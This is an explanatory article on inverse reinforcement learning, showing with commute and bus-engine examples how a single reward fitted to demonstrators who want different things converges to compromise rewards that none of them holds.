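# Biases from Fitting One Reward Function to Demonstrators Who Want Different Things

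## Inferring rewards from demonstrations, and what pooling assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing an agent might do, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain a record of behaviour. Engineers use this approach for tasks that people perform easily but cannot readily score, such as driving. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists had by then worked on nearly the same problem for more than a decade, because a model of what people want lets them forecast the response to a tax or price that nobody has tried yet.

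The people or agents whose behavior is recorded are the *demonstrators*. Much of the theory assumes one demonstrator, or several who all want the same thing. Real records usually mix demonstrators who want different things, but analysts often fit one reward function to all of them. The fitted reward may not describe what any of them wants, and its errors depend on how the demonstrators differ.

### A commute as a decision problem

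Suppose a woman drives to work each morning. A *state* is a situation in which she has to choose, such as being at home or at a junction on the ring road. An *action* is an option she has there. From home she can take the town road, which gets her to work in 30 minutes, or the ring road, which gets her to the junction in 10. At the junction she can take a tunnel (10 minutes, €3 toll) or a bridge (16 minutes, free).

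The *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state after each action. Here every road leads where the map shows, but the transition would be random if a tunnel closed without warning one morning in ten. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes how she drives. The *reward* is a number for each action in each state. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. For a half-hour drive γ = 1 will do, but γ matters a good deal for decisions whose consequences arrive over years.

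Analysts usually build the reward from a few measurable features and put a weight on each. Suppose each minute lowers this driver's reward by 0.1 and each euro lowers it by 0.2. Her three routes then compare as follows, with probabilities from the model described below.

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Total reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road, then tunnel | 20 | €3 | −2.6 | 37.4% |
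| Ring road, then bridge | 26 | none | −2.6 | 37.4% |
| Town road | 30 | none | −3.0 | 25.1% |

### The maximum-entropy model

A driver who always maximised her reward would never take the town road. Real drivers sometimes do, so a usable model has to give inferior choices some probability. The standard one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the probability of a whole path grows exponentially with its total reward. For a single choice, the rule reads

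π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the reward has no influence, so the driver takes each of her three routes a third of the time. The table uses β = 1. At β = 5 the probability that she takes the town road falls to about 6%.

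The value of a state needs some care, because it has to allow for the fact that later choices will be probabilistic too:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

At the junction both options are worth −1.6, and the formula gives −1.6 + log 2, or about −0.91, because having two equally good options is worth a little more than having one. Including the 10-minute drive to the junction, the ring road is worth −1.91 from home, against −3.0 for the town road. The choice rule then gives 75% to 25%, which matches the table. An older variant of the model, which values each state by its best option alone, would value the ring road at −2.6 and predict a 60% chance of taking it, so fitting it to the same record would give different weights.

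Fitting uses the rule in reverse, to infer the weights from recorded trips. The analyst guesses some weights, computes the policy they imply, and compares the average amount of each feature in the recorded and modelled trips. These averages, discounted where γ is below 1, are the *feature expectations*. The modelled driver in the table averages 24.8 minutes and €1.12 in tolls per trip. If the recorded trips match on tolls but average 23 minutes, the weight on minutes is too small, so the analyst raises it, and keeps adjusting the weights until the averages agree. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, show that the resulting weights are also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights under which the recorded choices are most probable.

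The method gets its name from a third description of the same solution, in which it selects the highest-entropy policy among the many that reproduce the recorded averages. This is the policy whose choices are as spread out as the averages allow. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the reward weights as the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the matching. They also restate an older guarantee that if the demonstrator's true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a policy that matches the feature expectations gets the same expected reward as the demonstrator, even if the fitted weights are wrong.

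### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Imagine a second commuter whose weights are half as large, 0.05 per minute and 0.1 per euro, and whose β is 2. Her choice probabilities are identical to the first commuter's. Multiplying the value equation through by β shows why:

β Q(s, a) = β r(s, a) + γ E[log Σ_b exp(β Q(s′, b))].

The unknown in this equation is βQ, which depends only on βr, the roads and γ. Behaviour therefore determines β times the reward weights, but not β and the weights separately. An erratic driver with strong preferences can produce the same data as a steady driver with mild ones. Analysts usually set β to 1, so a small fitted weight can mean either weak preference or unreliable choice. Behaviour still determines the ratios of weights, such as the 50 cents a minute, or €30 an hour, at which both commuters value their time.

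Besides its scale, a reward can be changed in other ways that leave behaviour the same. Adding 0.5 to the reward for taking the ring road from home, and subtracting 0.5 from the rewards for both the tunnel and the bridge, keeps every route's total and therefore every choice probability unchanged. In general, for any function h of the state, replacing r(s, a) with r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s) leaves behaviour unchanged. However, the two rewards can predict different behaviour when the environment changes. If the town opened an exit that took ring-road drivers straight to work after 10 minutes, the original reward would predict the ring road on 88% of mornings and the altered one on 92%. Rawat and Rust give the extreme case of using the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as a reward, which reproduces anybody's behaviour perfectly but can still forecast badly once the transitions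 change.

To settle on one reward, analysts add assumptions from outside the data. They may limit the reward to a few features, as in the commute, or assume they know the reward of one action in each state, an "anchor" such as zero for not buying. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, attribute the difference in practice between economics and machine learning to their different purposes. Economists want to simulate a policy that does not exist yet, such as a new coupon, so they need the exact reward and accept the strong anchor assumption. Much machine learning work needs only a set of rewards compatible with the data. These difficulties arise even with one perfectly consistent demonstrator, so differences between people do not cause them.

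### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Econometricians arrived at the same model separately, and their standard example has a single decision-maker. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used ten years of Zurcher's records, for a subsample of 104 buses, to infer which costs would make those decisions sensible. Rust described this as solving the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, thirteen years before Ng and Russell's paper.

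The parts correspond to those in the commute example. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. The reward is minus the running cost, which rises with mileage, if the engine is kept, or minus the cost of a new engine if it is replaced. Keeping the engine lets the mileage climb by a random amount, and replacing it resets the mileage to zero. The discount factor matters because a new engine costs money now but saves money for years.

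Without some source of randomness, the theory implies that Zurcher replaces every engine as soon as it passes a certain mileage. His actual replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust explained this spread by things Zurcher saw that the records left out, such as a failed component that sent the bus in for repair, or a workshop with no free bay. The model therefore adds a *taste shock* to each option's reward, a random term that the decision-maker knows but the statistician doesn't. The shocks are drawn independently each month from the extreme value (or Gumbel) distribution, which is bell-like with a longer right tail. Zurcher always picks the best option, shocks included, but his choices look random to an outsider. A model in which a forward-looking agent chooses among a few options subject to taste shocks is called a *dynamic discrete choice model*.

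Zurcher's data also show how weakly behaviour constrains a reward. For the newer buses, Rust estimated the model twice, once with a discount factor of 0.9999 and once assuming Zurcher ignored the future. In the second version, running costs rise about 23 times as steeply with mileage, but the fit is only slightly worse, a difference significant at the 3% level. Behaviour also left the scale of the reward undetermined. The estimated replacement cost was 11.7 in arbitrary units, and Rust needed Zurcher's actual cost of $9,499 per replacement to work out that one unit was roughly $810. Few datasets of human behaviour include this kind of outside information, which separates the size of the reward from the size of the noise. As another unusual check, Rust showed Zurcher several estimated curves of replacement probability against mileage, and Zurcher picked the ones from Rust's preferred specifications.

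### Two readings of one formula

When the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, the probability that an option comes out on top is

exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ),

where σ is the scale of the shocks. This is the multinomial logit formula of econometrics, and it is the maximum-entropy rule with β = 1/σ. (Economists often write β for the discount factor; here β always means the rationality parameter and γ the discount factor.) The match extends to the long-run values, since averaging over future shocks produces the same log-of-a-sum formula as before. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence in full: the same reward and discount factor give the same values, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded trajectories. No quantity of choice data can favour one account over the other.

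Machine learning and econometrics interpret the odd choices differently. In machine learning, the extra randomness commonly represents mistakes, as Gleave and Toyer explain, so taking the town road one morning is a lapse. In econometrics, it represents reasons missing from the log, so taking the town road was right for the driver that morning. A planner should correct such choices under the first interpretation but respect them under the second. When the record comes from several people, there is a third possibility, that the trips on the town road may come from drivers who prefer it.

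### One reward for everybody

A *pooled fit* estimates one reward function from all demonstrators' data as if one agent had produced it. With demonstrators i and times t, the analyst chooses the weights θ and the parameter β to maximise

Σ_i Σ_t log π_θ,β(a_it | s_it).

θ and β have no subscript i, so pooling assumes that every trajectory comes from one reward and one β. Given the state, each recorded action is an independent draw from the same probabilities, whoever took it. Since behaviour reveals only the product of β and the weights, that product has to be the same for every demonstrator. Two drivers with identical tastes violate the assumption if one of them chooses more erratically. The standard set-up also assumes that everyone shares one discount factor and one set of beliefs about where actions lead.

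The assumption allows people to behave differently because their circumstances differ. Ziebart and colleagues learn one set of weights from thousands of trips with different destinations, which is not a problem by itself. But the assumption rules out any lasting difference between people in the same state. Once the state is known, neither who the driver is nor what they chose yesterday should help predict today's choice.

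We cannot check this with the pooled likelihood, because it depends only on how often each action occurs in each state. Shuffling the drivers' names across the rows of the log does not change the estimate. If a quarter of trips use the town road, the pooled fit is the same whether every driver takes it one morning in four or one driver in four takes it every day. A group of demonstrators who share one reward function is called a *type*, and most datasets do not include each demonstrator's type.

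Rust did have labels for buses, though not for people, and could test whether one set of parameters fit them all. Comparing the newer buses with an older group, Rust overwhelmingly rejected a common set (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 85 on four degrees of freedom). Most of that statistic comes from differences in how far the buses drove each month. The replacement decisions alone give about 8.6 on two degrees of freedom. If the groups shared one set of costs, a statistic at least that large would occur about 1.4% of the time, so this is also evidence against shared costs, but much weaker. Rust had also chosen to study a single manager partly to avoid the bias that differences between decision-makers cause when a study combines many of them.

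Most analysts who pool have no such test, and many do not present pooling as a choice. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists multiple reward functions among the extensions to traditional methods, so a single reward is the default. Kang's notes define the data as draws from a single expert policy, but the motivating examples include physicians' treatment decisions and customers' coupon and purchase histories, which normally come from many people. Training data from robot teleoperation also come from several people, who steer the machine by remote control.

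Driving logs are the best-documented case. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of travel from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and estimated what they called the drivers' "collective utility function" over 22 road features. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route overlapped the real one for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a simple fastest-route rule. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved its measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Pooling can evidently work well, but both scores are averages over trips, and a reward function can score well on average without describing any individual driver.

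Pooling can distort the inferred reward in several ways. Even with unlimited data, a pooled fit converges to a *pseudo-true reward* that may not be any demonstrator's. When people split between distinct ways of acting, the fit can produce a compromise that nobody performs (*mode averaging*). Opposed preferences can look like random choice, with the estimated weights shrinking towards zero (*attenuation*). A minority that wants something different can look unskilled at what the majority wants. Lasting differences between people (*unobserved heterogeneity* in economics) can look like habit, as if making a choice once made it more attractive the next time. A mixture of consistent people can also look like one person with a bias that none of them has.

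## What a single reward converges to when demonstrators differ

As the data grow, a reward fitted to pooled demonstrations converges to the demonstrators' shared reward if they have one, up to changes that leave behaviour the same. If their rewards differ, it converges to the reward that makes their recorded choices most probable on average, although no single agent made those choices. Econometricians call the parameters that a wrong model converges to "pseudo-true", so this limit is the pseudo-true reward. More data make the estimate more precise but do not move the limit. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a model only approximately explains a single demonstrator's behaviour, no number of demonstrations removes the bias.

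The limit depends on how the demonstrators choose actions and on which reward functions the analyst allows. Demonstrators of type k supply a share w_k of the trajectories and follow policy π_k. Their *visit frequency* d_k(s, a) is the average number of times per trajectory that they take action a in state s, with later visits discounted when γ is below 1. Summing over actions gives d_k(s), the average number of visits to state s.

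### Demonstrators who never make mistakes

Suppose that every type maximises its own reward without error, and an analyst looks for one reward under which the pooled behaviour is optimal. The expected return of a policy is the sum of its visit frequencies times the rewards. The average return of the whole population under a candidate reward r is therefore

Σ_k w_k Σ_{s,a} d_k(s, a) r(s, a).

Let V be the most that any policy can collect under r. No type collects more than V, so the population's average reaches V only if every type collects V. A reward therefore makes the pooled behaviour optimal only if it makes each type's policy optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) work with the *feasible reward set*, the set of rewards that make a given behaviour optimal. They combine several demonstrators by keeping only the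 rewards that their sets have in common. The result doesn't depend on the shares w_k, so one driver in a thousand restricts it as much as the other 999 do.

In the commute example, a hurried driver values time at €60 an hour and a thrifty one at €15. The tunnel takes 20 minutes and costs €3, while the bridge takes 26 minutes and is free, so the hurried driver always takes the tunnel and the thrifty one always takes the bridge. If a single reward subtracts x for each minute and y for each euro, both routes are optimal only if 20x + 3y = 26x. This means y = 2x, which values time at €30 an hour. Neither driver has this reward, and it makes both choices optimal only because it gives the two routes equal value.

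The fitted reward can also be absurd. Replace the thrifty driver with one who takes the town road because she dislikes fast traffic, and let the analyst's features include only minutes and tolls. The town road and the tunnel must now tie, and neither may score below the bridge. The second requirement gives 30x ≤ 26x, so x cannot be positive. Apart from zero weights, the only rewards that make both drivers' routes optimal imply that drivers enjoy every extra minute and every euro of toll. For example, a reward of +0.3 per minute and +1 per euro gives 9.0 for both of their routes and 7.8 for the bridge. If the thrifty driver is added back, all three routes must tie, which only zero weights allow.

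The same collapse happens with any reward function, however flexible, once the types between them take every action in every state. Every action must then be equally good, so Q(s, a) = V(s) throughout, and the reward has to be

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

This is a zero reward after the h transformation of the previous section, with h = −V, which leaves behaviour unchanged. It is compatible with the data because it makes all behaviour optimal. Even when the types do not cover every action, a constant reward always belongs to the common set, so Kim and colleagues need extra criteria to avoid selecting it.

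Intersecting feasible sets is a sensible method when the demonstrators share a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an optimal agent alongside less skilled ones, such as racing drivers ranging from professionals to amateurs, and shows that the extra demonstrators can shrink the set of compatible rewards significantly. Kim and colleagues do not need an optimal agent. They give each demonstrator an allowance, which is a declared limit on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best return. Their guarantees assume that the allowances do not exclude the reward the analyst is looking for, an assumption that easily fails when there are several true rewards. In the commute example, the hurried driver's reward is excluded once the analyst adds the thrifty driver's record with an allowance of zero.

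### Rewards built from features

Under the softmax rule every option has some probability, so a single odd trip no longer rules out a reward. It only makes the reward less plausible, and the types' shares begin to matter. Take a reward that is linear in features, r = θ·φ(s, a), and set β to 1. The log-probability of a choice is its long-run value minus the value of the state:

log π_θ(a | s) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ E[V_θ(s′)] − V_θ(s).

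Now add these terms along a trajectory, discounting each step by another factor of γ. On average the value of each next state cancels against the value subtracted one step later, so only the value of the starting state s₀ survives. Up to a constant, the average log-likelihood is then, as Gleave and Toyer derive,

L(θ) = θ·φ̄ − V_θ(s₀),

where φ̄ stands for the feature expectations of the data. In a mixed population these are the share-weighted average Σ_k w_k φ_k of the types' own feature expectations.

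To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to θ. The derivative of the first term is φ̄. The derivative of a log-of-a-sum is an average of the derivatives inside it, weighted by the choice probabilities, and following this through all the later steps gives the feature expectations of the fitted policy, φ(π_θ). The maximum is where the two agree:

φ(π_θ) = Σ_k w_k φ_k.

The types' reward weights θ_k do not appear in this condition. The pooled fit averages the demonstrators' behavior, then finds the weights with which one softmax agent would behave the same way on average. These weights generally differ from the average of the θ_k.

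The same estimate has a geometric reading. Write π̄(a | s) for the frequency of action a among all recorded visits to state s. The average log-likelihood depends on θ only through the gap between π̄ and π_θ in each state, weighted by how often the state occurs. The measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

Σ_a π̄(a | s) log( π̄(a | s) / π_θ(a | s) ),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The fit therefore picks the softmax agent closest to the pooled frequencies. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, describes this as an "M-projection" of the data onto the family of maximum-entropy models. The divergence is not symmetric. It grows very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that people often do, but it is more lenient towards a model that spreads probability over things they seldom do. The fit therefore tries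 to cover every sizeable type, which is how people who split between two targets can produce a model that often lands between them.

Suppose half the drivers are hurried and half are thrifty, but both types now choose by the softmax rule. Each minute lowers either type's reward by 0.3. Each euro lowers it by 0.3 for the hurried drivers and by 1.2 for the thrifty ones, so their values of time are still €60 and €15 an hour. The table shows the pooled fit for three sets of mornings, one with a €3 tunnel toll, one with a €9 toll, and one with each toll on half the mornings.

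| Reward | Weight per minute | Weight per euro | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried drivers | 0.300 | 0.300 | €60 |
| Thrifty drivers | 0.300 | 1.200 | €15 |
| Pooled fit, €3 toll | 0.300 | 0.671 | €27 |
| Pooled fit, €9 toll | 0.300 | 0.393 | €46 |
| Pooled fit, both tolls | 0.215 | 0.359 | €36 |

At the €3 toll, the hurried drivers take the tunnel on 65% of mornings and the thrifty ones on 11%. Together they average 24.3 minutes and €1.15 per trip, and a single driver with the weights in the third row has the same averages. That driver's toll weight is 0.671, which is below the average of the two true weights, 0.75.

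At the €9 toll, the pooled fit values drivers' time at €46 an hour instead of €27, even though they are the same people with the same preferences. Most of the thrifty drivers had already left the tunnel at €3, so the higher toll moves few of them, and the population looks less sensitive to each euro. The pseudo-true reward therefore depends on the choices the population faced while the analyst was recording, as well as on the population itself.

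In the last row, both types lose exactly 0.3 per minute, but the fit gives 0.215. Only a weight of 0.3 per minute reproduces how the drivers who avoid the tunnel divide between the bridge and the town road. With that weight, matching the tunnel share requires a weight of 0.671 per euro at the €3 toll but 0.393 at the €9 toll. A single driver with linear weights therefore cannot match all the route shares at both tolls, so the fit spreads the error across both weights, including the time weight, on which both types agree. It predicts a tunnel share of 46.5% at the €3 toll, where the true share is 38.3%, and 9.2% at the €9 toll, where the true share is 11.9%.

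### A reward free to take any value

A more flexible reward removes this kind of misfit. Suppose the drivers face a single decision with a fixed menu of options, and the analyst may give each option any reward at all. The softmax rule can then produce any set of probabilities that are all above zero, including the pooled ones, so the divergence falls to zero. The pseudo-true reward is

r(a) = log Σ_k w_k π_k(a) + c,

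where c is an arbitrary constant.

This formula differs from the average of the types' rewards. Each type's reward is log π_k(a) plus a constant, so averaging the rewards averages the logarithms, Σ_k w_k log π_k(a), whereas the pooled reward is the logarithm of the average probability. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, and the difference is larger for options the types disagree about more. If the types are not too far apart, the difference is about half the variance of log π_k(a) across types.

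In the example, the two types of drivers disagree about the tunnel. At the €3 toll, the hurried drivers rate it 0.9 above the bridge and the thrifty ones rate it 1.8 below, an average of −0.45, but in the pooled reward it is only 0.21 below the bridge. The town road is not distorted in this way, because both types rate it 1.2 below the bridge and it is also 1.2 below in the pooled reward.

With many states, the frequencies depend on who gets to each state. Type k visits state s on average d_k(s) times per trajectory and takes action a there with probability π_k(a | s). Counting the visits and the actions across the whole population gives the pooled policy:

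π̄(a | s) = Σ_k w_k d_k(s) π_k(a | s) / Σ_k w_k d_k(s).

Each type of demonstrator counts in proportion to how often it appears in a state, so its weight changes from state to state. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) likewise uses state-dependent weights to describe the policy behind a mixed dataset.

Suppose, for instance, that ring-road drivers and town drivers are equally common. The ring-road drivers take the ring road on 90% of mornings and, once at the junction, choose the tunnel 80% of the time. The town drivers take the ring road on 10% of mornings and then choose the tunnel 20% of the time. At home, the pooled policy takes the ring road half the time. At the junction, nine out of ten drivers are ring-road drivers, so the pooled probability of the tunnel is

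(0.45 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2) / 0.50 = 74%.

A plain average of the two policies would give 50%, which would send 25% of all trips through the tunnel when the true figure is 37%. The pooled policy matches the true figure (50% × 74% = 37%). The section on habit covers how the selection of who reaches a state can distort the inferred preferences.

The pooled policy matches the visits in general, not just in this example. For any way of behaving in a given environment, including drawing a new policy at the start of each trajectory, dividing the visits to each state-action pair by the visits to its state gives a policy with the same visit frequencies. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove this in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, under a mild technical condition that always holds when γ is below 1. The matching policy depends on γ because discounting changes how much late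 visits count.

Some reward always fits such a policy perfectly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem that any policy giving every action a positive probability is the softmax policy of the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

for any function v of the state. With v = 0 this is the logarithm of the choice probabilities, the reward that Rawat and Rust use to show how little a perfect fit can mean. Nothing in the theorem requires that one agent produced the policy. If we insert the pooled policy of the ring-road and town drivers, we get a reward of −0.69 for both roads out of home, −0.30 for the tunnel and −1.35 for the bridge. An imaginary driver with this reward reproduces every choice frequency and every visit frequency in the mixed data.

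### Why a perfect fit does not show that people are alike

A flexible pooled fit therefore always matches the choice frequencies exactly, however many types the population contains. With |S| states and |A| actions, the data contain |S|(|A| − 1) independent frequencies, and the reward has at least as many free values. Even the linear reward with two weights fits perfectly when the toll is always €3, because three routes give only two independent frequencies.

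A restricted reward can fail to fit the data, as it did with both tolls, but the error alone is not enough to identify the cause. An analyst who sees the error might conclude that the features are too crude and give the €3 and €9 tolls separate weights. The fit then becomes perfect, but it describes a driver who minds a €9 toll only 1.8 times as much as a €3 toll, although every driver in the population minds it three times as much. The separate weights make a difference between drivers look like a feature of one driver's taste.

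More trajectories don't help either. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) gives a bound on the error in cloning a mixed dataset with a single policy that depends only on the current state. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, so four times the data halves it. The clone converges to the pooled policy and the demonstrators' average return, with no sign that there was more than one demonstrator.

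Differences between people show up in whole trajectories. A policy is *Markov* if its action probabilities depend only on the current state. In a mixed population, we can think of each person as drawing one Markov policy and keeping it. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) point out in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* that such a mixture need not behave like any single Markov policy, because the actions are no longer independent given the states. An early action is evidence about which policy the person drew, which helps predict later actions.

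A single Markov policy treats the ring-road and town drivers' mornings as independent, because each morning starts from home. Under the pooled policy, a driver who takes the town road on Monday takes it again on Tuesday with probability 50%. In the actual population the probability is 82%, because a driver who takes the town road on Monday is nine times as likely to be a town driver as a ring-road driver. Over ten mornings, the pooled policy predicts that about 25% of drivers will take the town road exactly five times. In the actual population only about 0.15% do, since nearly everyone takes it either most mornings or few.

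One driver's record can never show whether the data came from a mixed population or from its pooled policy. Laroche and colleagues prove that any finite trajectory the original behaviour can produce also has a positive probability under the matching Markov policy. The two differ only in how often each trajectory occurs, so an analyst needs several choices from each of many people and a record of which choices belong together. Many datasets do not keep that record. Kang, for example, defines the data as independent triples of state, action and next state, and in that format a mixed population and its pooled policy are exactly the same.

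Even with full trajectories, dependence between choices does not prove that people differ, because a single agent with a memory can also produce it. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, one agent repeats an action a fixed number of times and then stops. If it repeats the action four times, a Markov agent that stops with probability 1/5 at each step has the same visit frequencies, but its trajectories vary in length, while the first agent's all have the same length. Separating lasting differences between people from memory or habit requires further assumptions.

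### When the pooled reward has a clear meaning

The pooled fit recovers a true reward if all types have the same βr, apart from changes that leave behaviour the same, and if the softmax rule describes how they deviate from the best choice. The second condition matters even when everyone wants the same thing. Kim and colleagues construct datasets from imperfect demonstrators who share one reward. A maximum-entropy fit to these datasets remains wrong by at least a fixed amount, even with a separate rationality parameter for each demonstrator, set to match their declared skill. Yet the demonstrations contain enough information to recover almost exactly what the optimal demonstrator would do. They attribute the difficulty to maximum likelihood's tendency to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, whether or not it is optimal.

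If the types share a reward but differ in β, a flexible pooled fit over one menu preserves the order of the options, because each type chooses better options more often. The same is true if their rewards differ but rank the options in the same way. However, the distances between options change. Suppose three options are worth 0, 1 and 2, and half the population has β = 3 while the other half chooses at random. The pooled reward then has steps of 0.13 and 1.22 instead of 1 and 1, so the middle option looks only slightly better than the worst.

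People can also share a reward but differ in how far ahead they look. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies demonstrators whose discount factors differ in this way, so they follow different optimal policies. Fitting them all with a single γ is a mistake, even though they share a reward. The variation is useful if we know which demonstrator is which, but a pooled fit discards those labels. Rolland and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition on the transition probabilities for two such demonstrators to determine the reward up to a constant, which a single one usually cannot do. If the state includes something that moves independently of everyone's actions, such as the weather or the stock market, the condition fails and no number of demonstrators determines the reward.

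If the types want different things but never visit the same states, for instance because they drive in two unconnected cities, the pooled policy in each city is the local drivers' policy. A flexible reward function is then right in both cities because it can assign different rewards in each. But if the analyst uses one set of feature weights for both cities, the linear fit is again a compromise between the types.

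A linear fit to pooled demonstrations preserves two kinds of average. The first is an average of outcomes. The guarantee of matching feature expectations also holds for a mixed population, so the fitted policy achieves the population's average return under any reward that is linear in the features. At the €3 toll, under the hurried drivers' reward, their own behaviour scores −7.31 and the thrifty drivers' behaviour scores −7.95. The fitted policy scores −7.63, exactly halfway. It summarises the traffic fairly, but it is worse for the hurried drivers than what they already do.

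The pooled fit also roughly averages the weights themselves when the types' weights are close together. Feature expectations then change almost in proportion to the weights, so matching the average features gives roughly the average weights. Types whose behaviour responds more strongly to the weights, perhaps because they face closer choices, count for more than their share. With toll weights of 0.70 and 0.80, the pooled fit at the €3 toll gives 0.749, almost exactly the average of 0.75. The original pair, 0.30 and 1.20, has the same average but gives 0.671. The section on prediction and planning discusses how similar the demonstrators must be for a guarantee.

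## Averaging across distinct ways of behaving

When demonstrators want nearly the same thing, a reward function fitted to their pooled data does little harm, because it falls between their individual rewards and close to each one. But when they split into groups that behave in clearly different ways, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, the fitted reward can favour something that every demonstrator avoided.

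### Two targets on a line

Suppose each demonstrator picks one number, x. Half aim at +1 and have the reward −5(x − 1)². The others aim at −1 and have the reward −5(x + 1)². With β = 1 and no future rewards to consider, the softmax rule gives x a normal distribution around the person's target, with variance 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1. People typically miss their target by about 0.3, while the two targets are 2 apart.

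An analyst who does not know about the groups fits one quadratic reward, −a(x − m)². Apart from a constant, this is linear in x and x², so the pooled fit has to match the averages of both. The average of x is 0. The average of x² is 1.1, of which 0.1 comes from people's imprecision and 1 from each target's distance from zero. An agent with the reward −a(x − m)² has mean m and variance 1/(2a), so m = 0 and a = 1/2.2, or about 0.45.

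The fitted reward is therefore −0.45x². It peaks at zero, which is nobody's target, and its weight is about one-eleventh of the true weight of 5, which makes the modeled agent look careless. The model predicts that 37% of choices fall within 0.5 of zero and about 6% fall beyond ±2. The real shares are 6% and less than 0.1%.

An agent that maximises the fitted reward picks x = 0, where every demonstrator loses 5 units by their own reward. When the demonstrators act for themselves, they lose 0.5 on average through imprecision. An agent that samples from the fitted distribution does even worse, losing 10.5 on average, because its choices are also widely scattered.

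How much this matters depends on the distance between the targets. With targets at ±d, each person loses 5d² at the midpoint, while the loss from their own imprecision is 0.5 regardless of d. The midpoint loss becomes the larger of the two when d passes 0.32, which is also when the pooled choices go from having one peak to having two.

| Targets | Variance of pooled choices | Fitted weight on x² | Cost of x = 0 to each person |
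|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 0.11 | 4.55 | 0.05 |
| ±0.3 | 0.19 | 2.63 | 0.45 |
| ±0.5 | 0.35 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| ±1 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 5.00 |

Even at ±1 the middle can be a sensible choice. If a planner has to pick one x for everybody, zero gives the highest average reward, since half the people would lose 20 units each at +1. Two people who share a thermostat and want 18 and 22 degrees may well settle on 20. But if a tree stands at zero and people steer around it, the recorded choices could be the same, and the quadratic fit would still peak at the tree.

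### A reward with two peaks

A more flexible reward removes the averaging. If the analyst may give every x any value, the pooled fit again converges to the logarithm of the average choice probability:

r(x) = log( ½ exp(−5(x − 1)²) + ½ exp(−5(x + 1)²) ).

This equals −0.69 at either target and −5 at zero. An agent with this reward reproduces the pooled choices exactly, and one that maximises it goes to +1 or −1.

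However, the reward has the same value at both peaks, which wrongly implies that everyone is equally content at either target. Each person loses 20 units at the other group's target, four times their loss at the middle. If a planner used the two-peaked reward and sent everyone to +1, the average loss would be 10, compared with 5 at zero, where the quadratic reward peaks.

The two-peaked reward also predicts choices badly when the options change. Suppose a new rule forbids any x above 0.5. People who aim at +1 will mostly choose values just below the limit, so about 51% of all choices will be below zero. But the two-peaked reward implies that an agent who can no longer reach +1 is just as happy at −1, so it predicts that 95% of choices will be below zero. We can't detect this mistake from the original data, because the reward fits them perfectly.

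### Averaging in the policy

A learner can also average behaviours without inferring a reward. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. Behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions, often uses a policy with one preferred steering angle plus normal noise of a fixed size. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the preferred angle is then the average of the recorded angles, so the learner drives into the obstacle.

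Averaging can happen even when the reward is known and correct. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a task that rewards an agent for reaching any of several symmetrically placed goals. From a point midway between them, a policy with a normal distribution of actions barely moves, because the pulls towards opposite goals cancel. A *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into an action in a series of small steps, can produce different actions from different noise, and it keeps moving towards the goals.

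Averaging in the policy and averaging in the reward therefore need different remedies. If a trained robot heads for the gap between two good routes, an analyst can check the fitted reward for that gap. If it is low, the reward is fine and the policy cannot represent two routes. If it is high, the reward needs fixing, because a better policy would only head for the gap more reliably.

### Covering every group or dropping some

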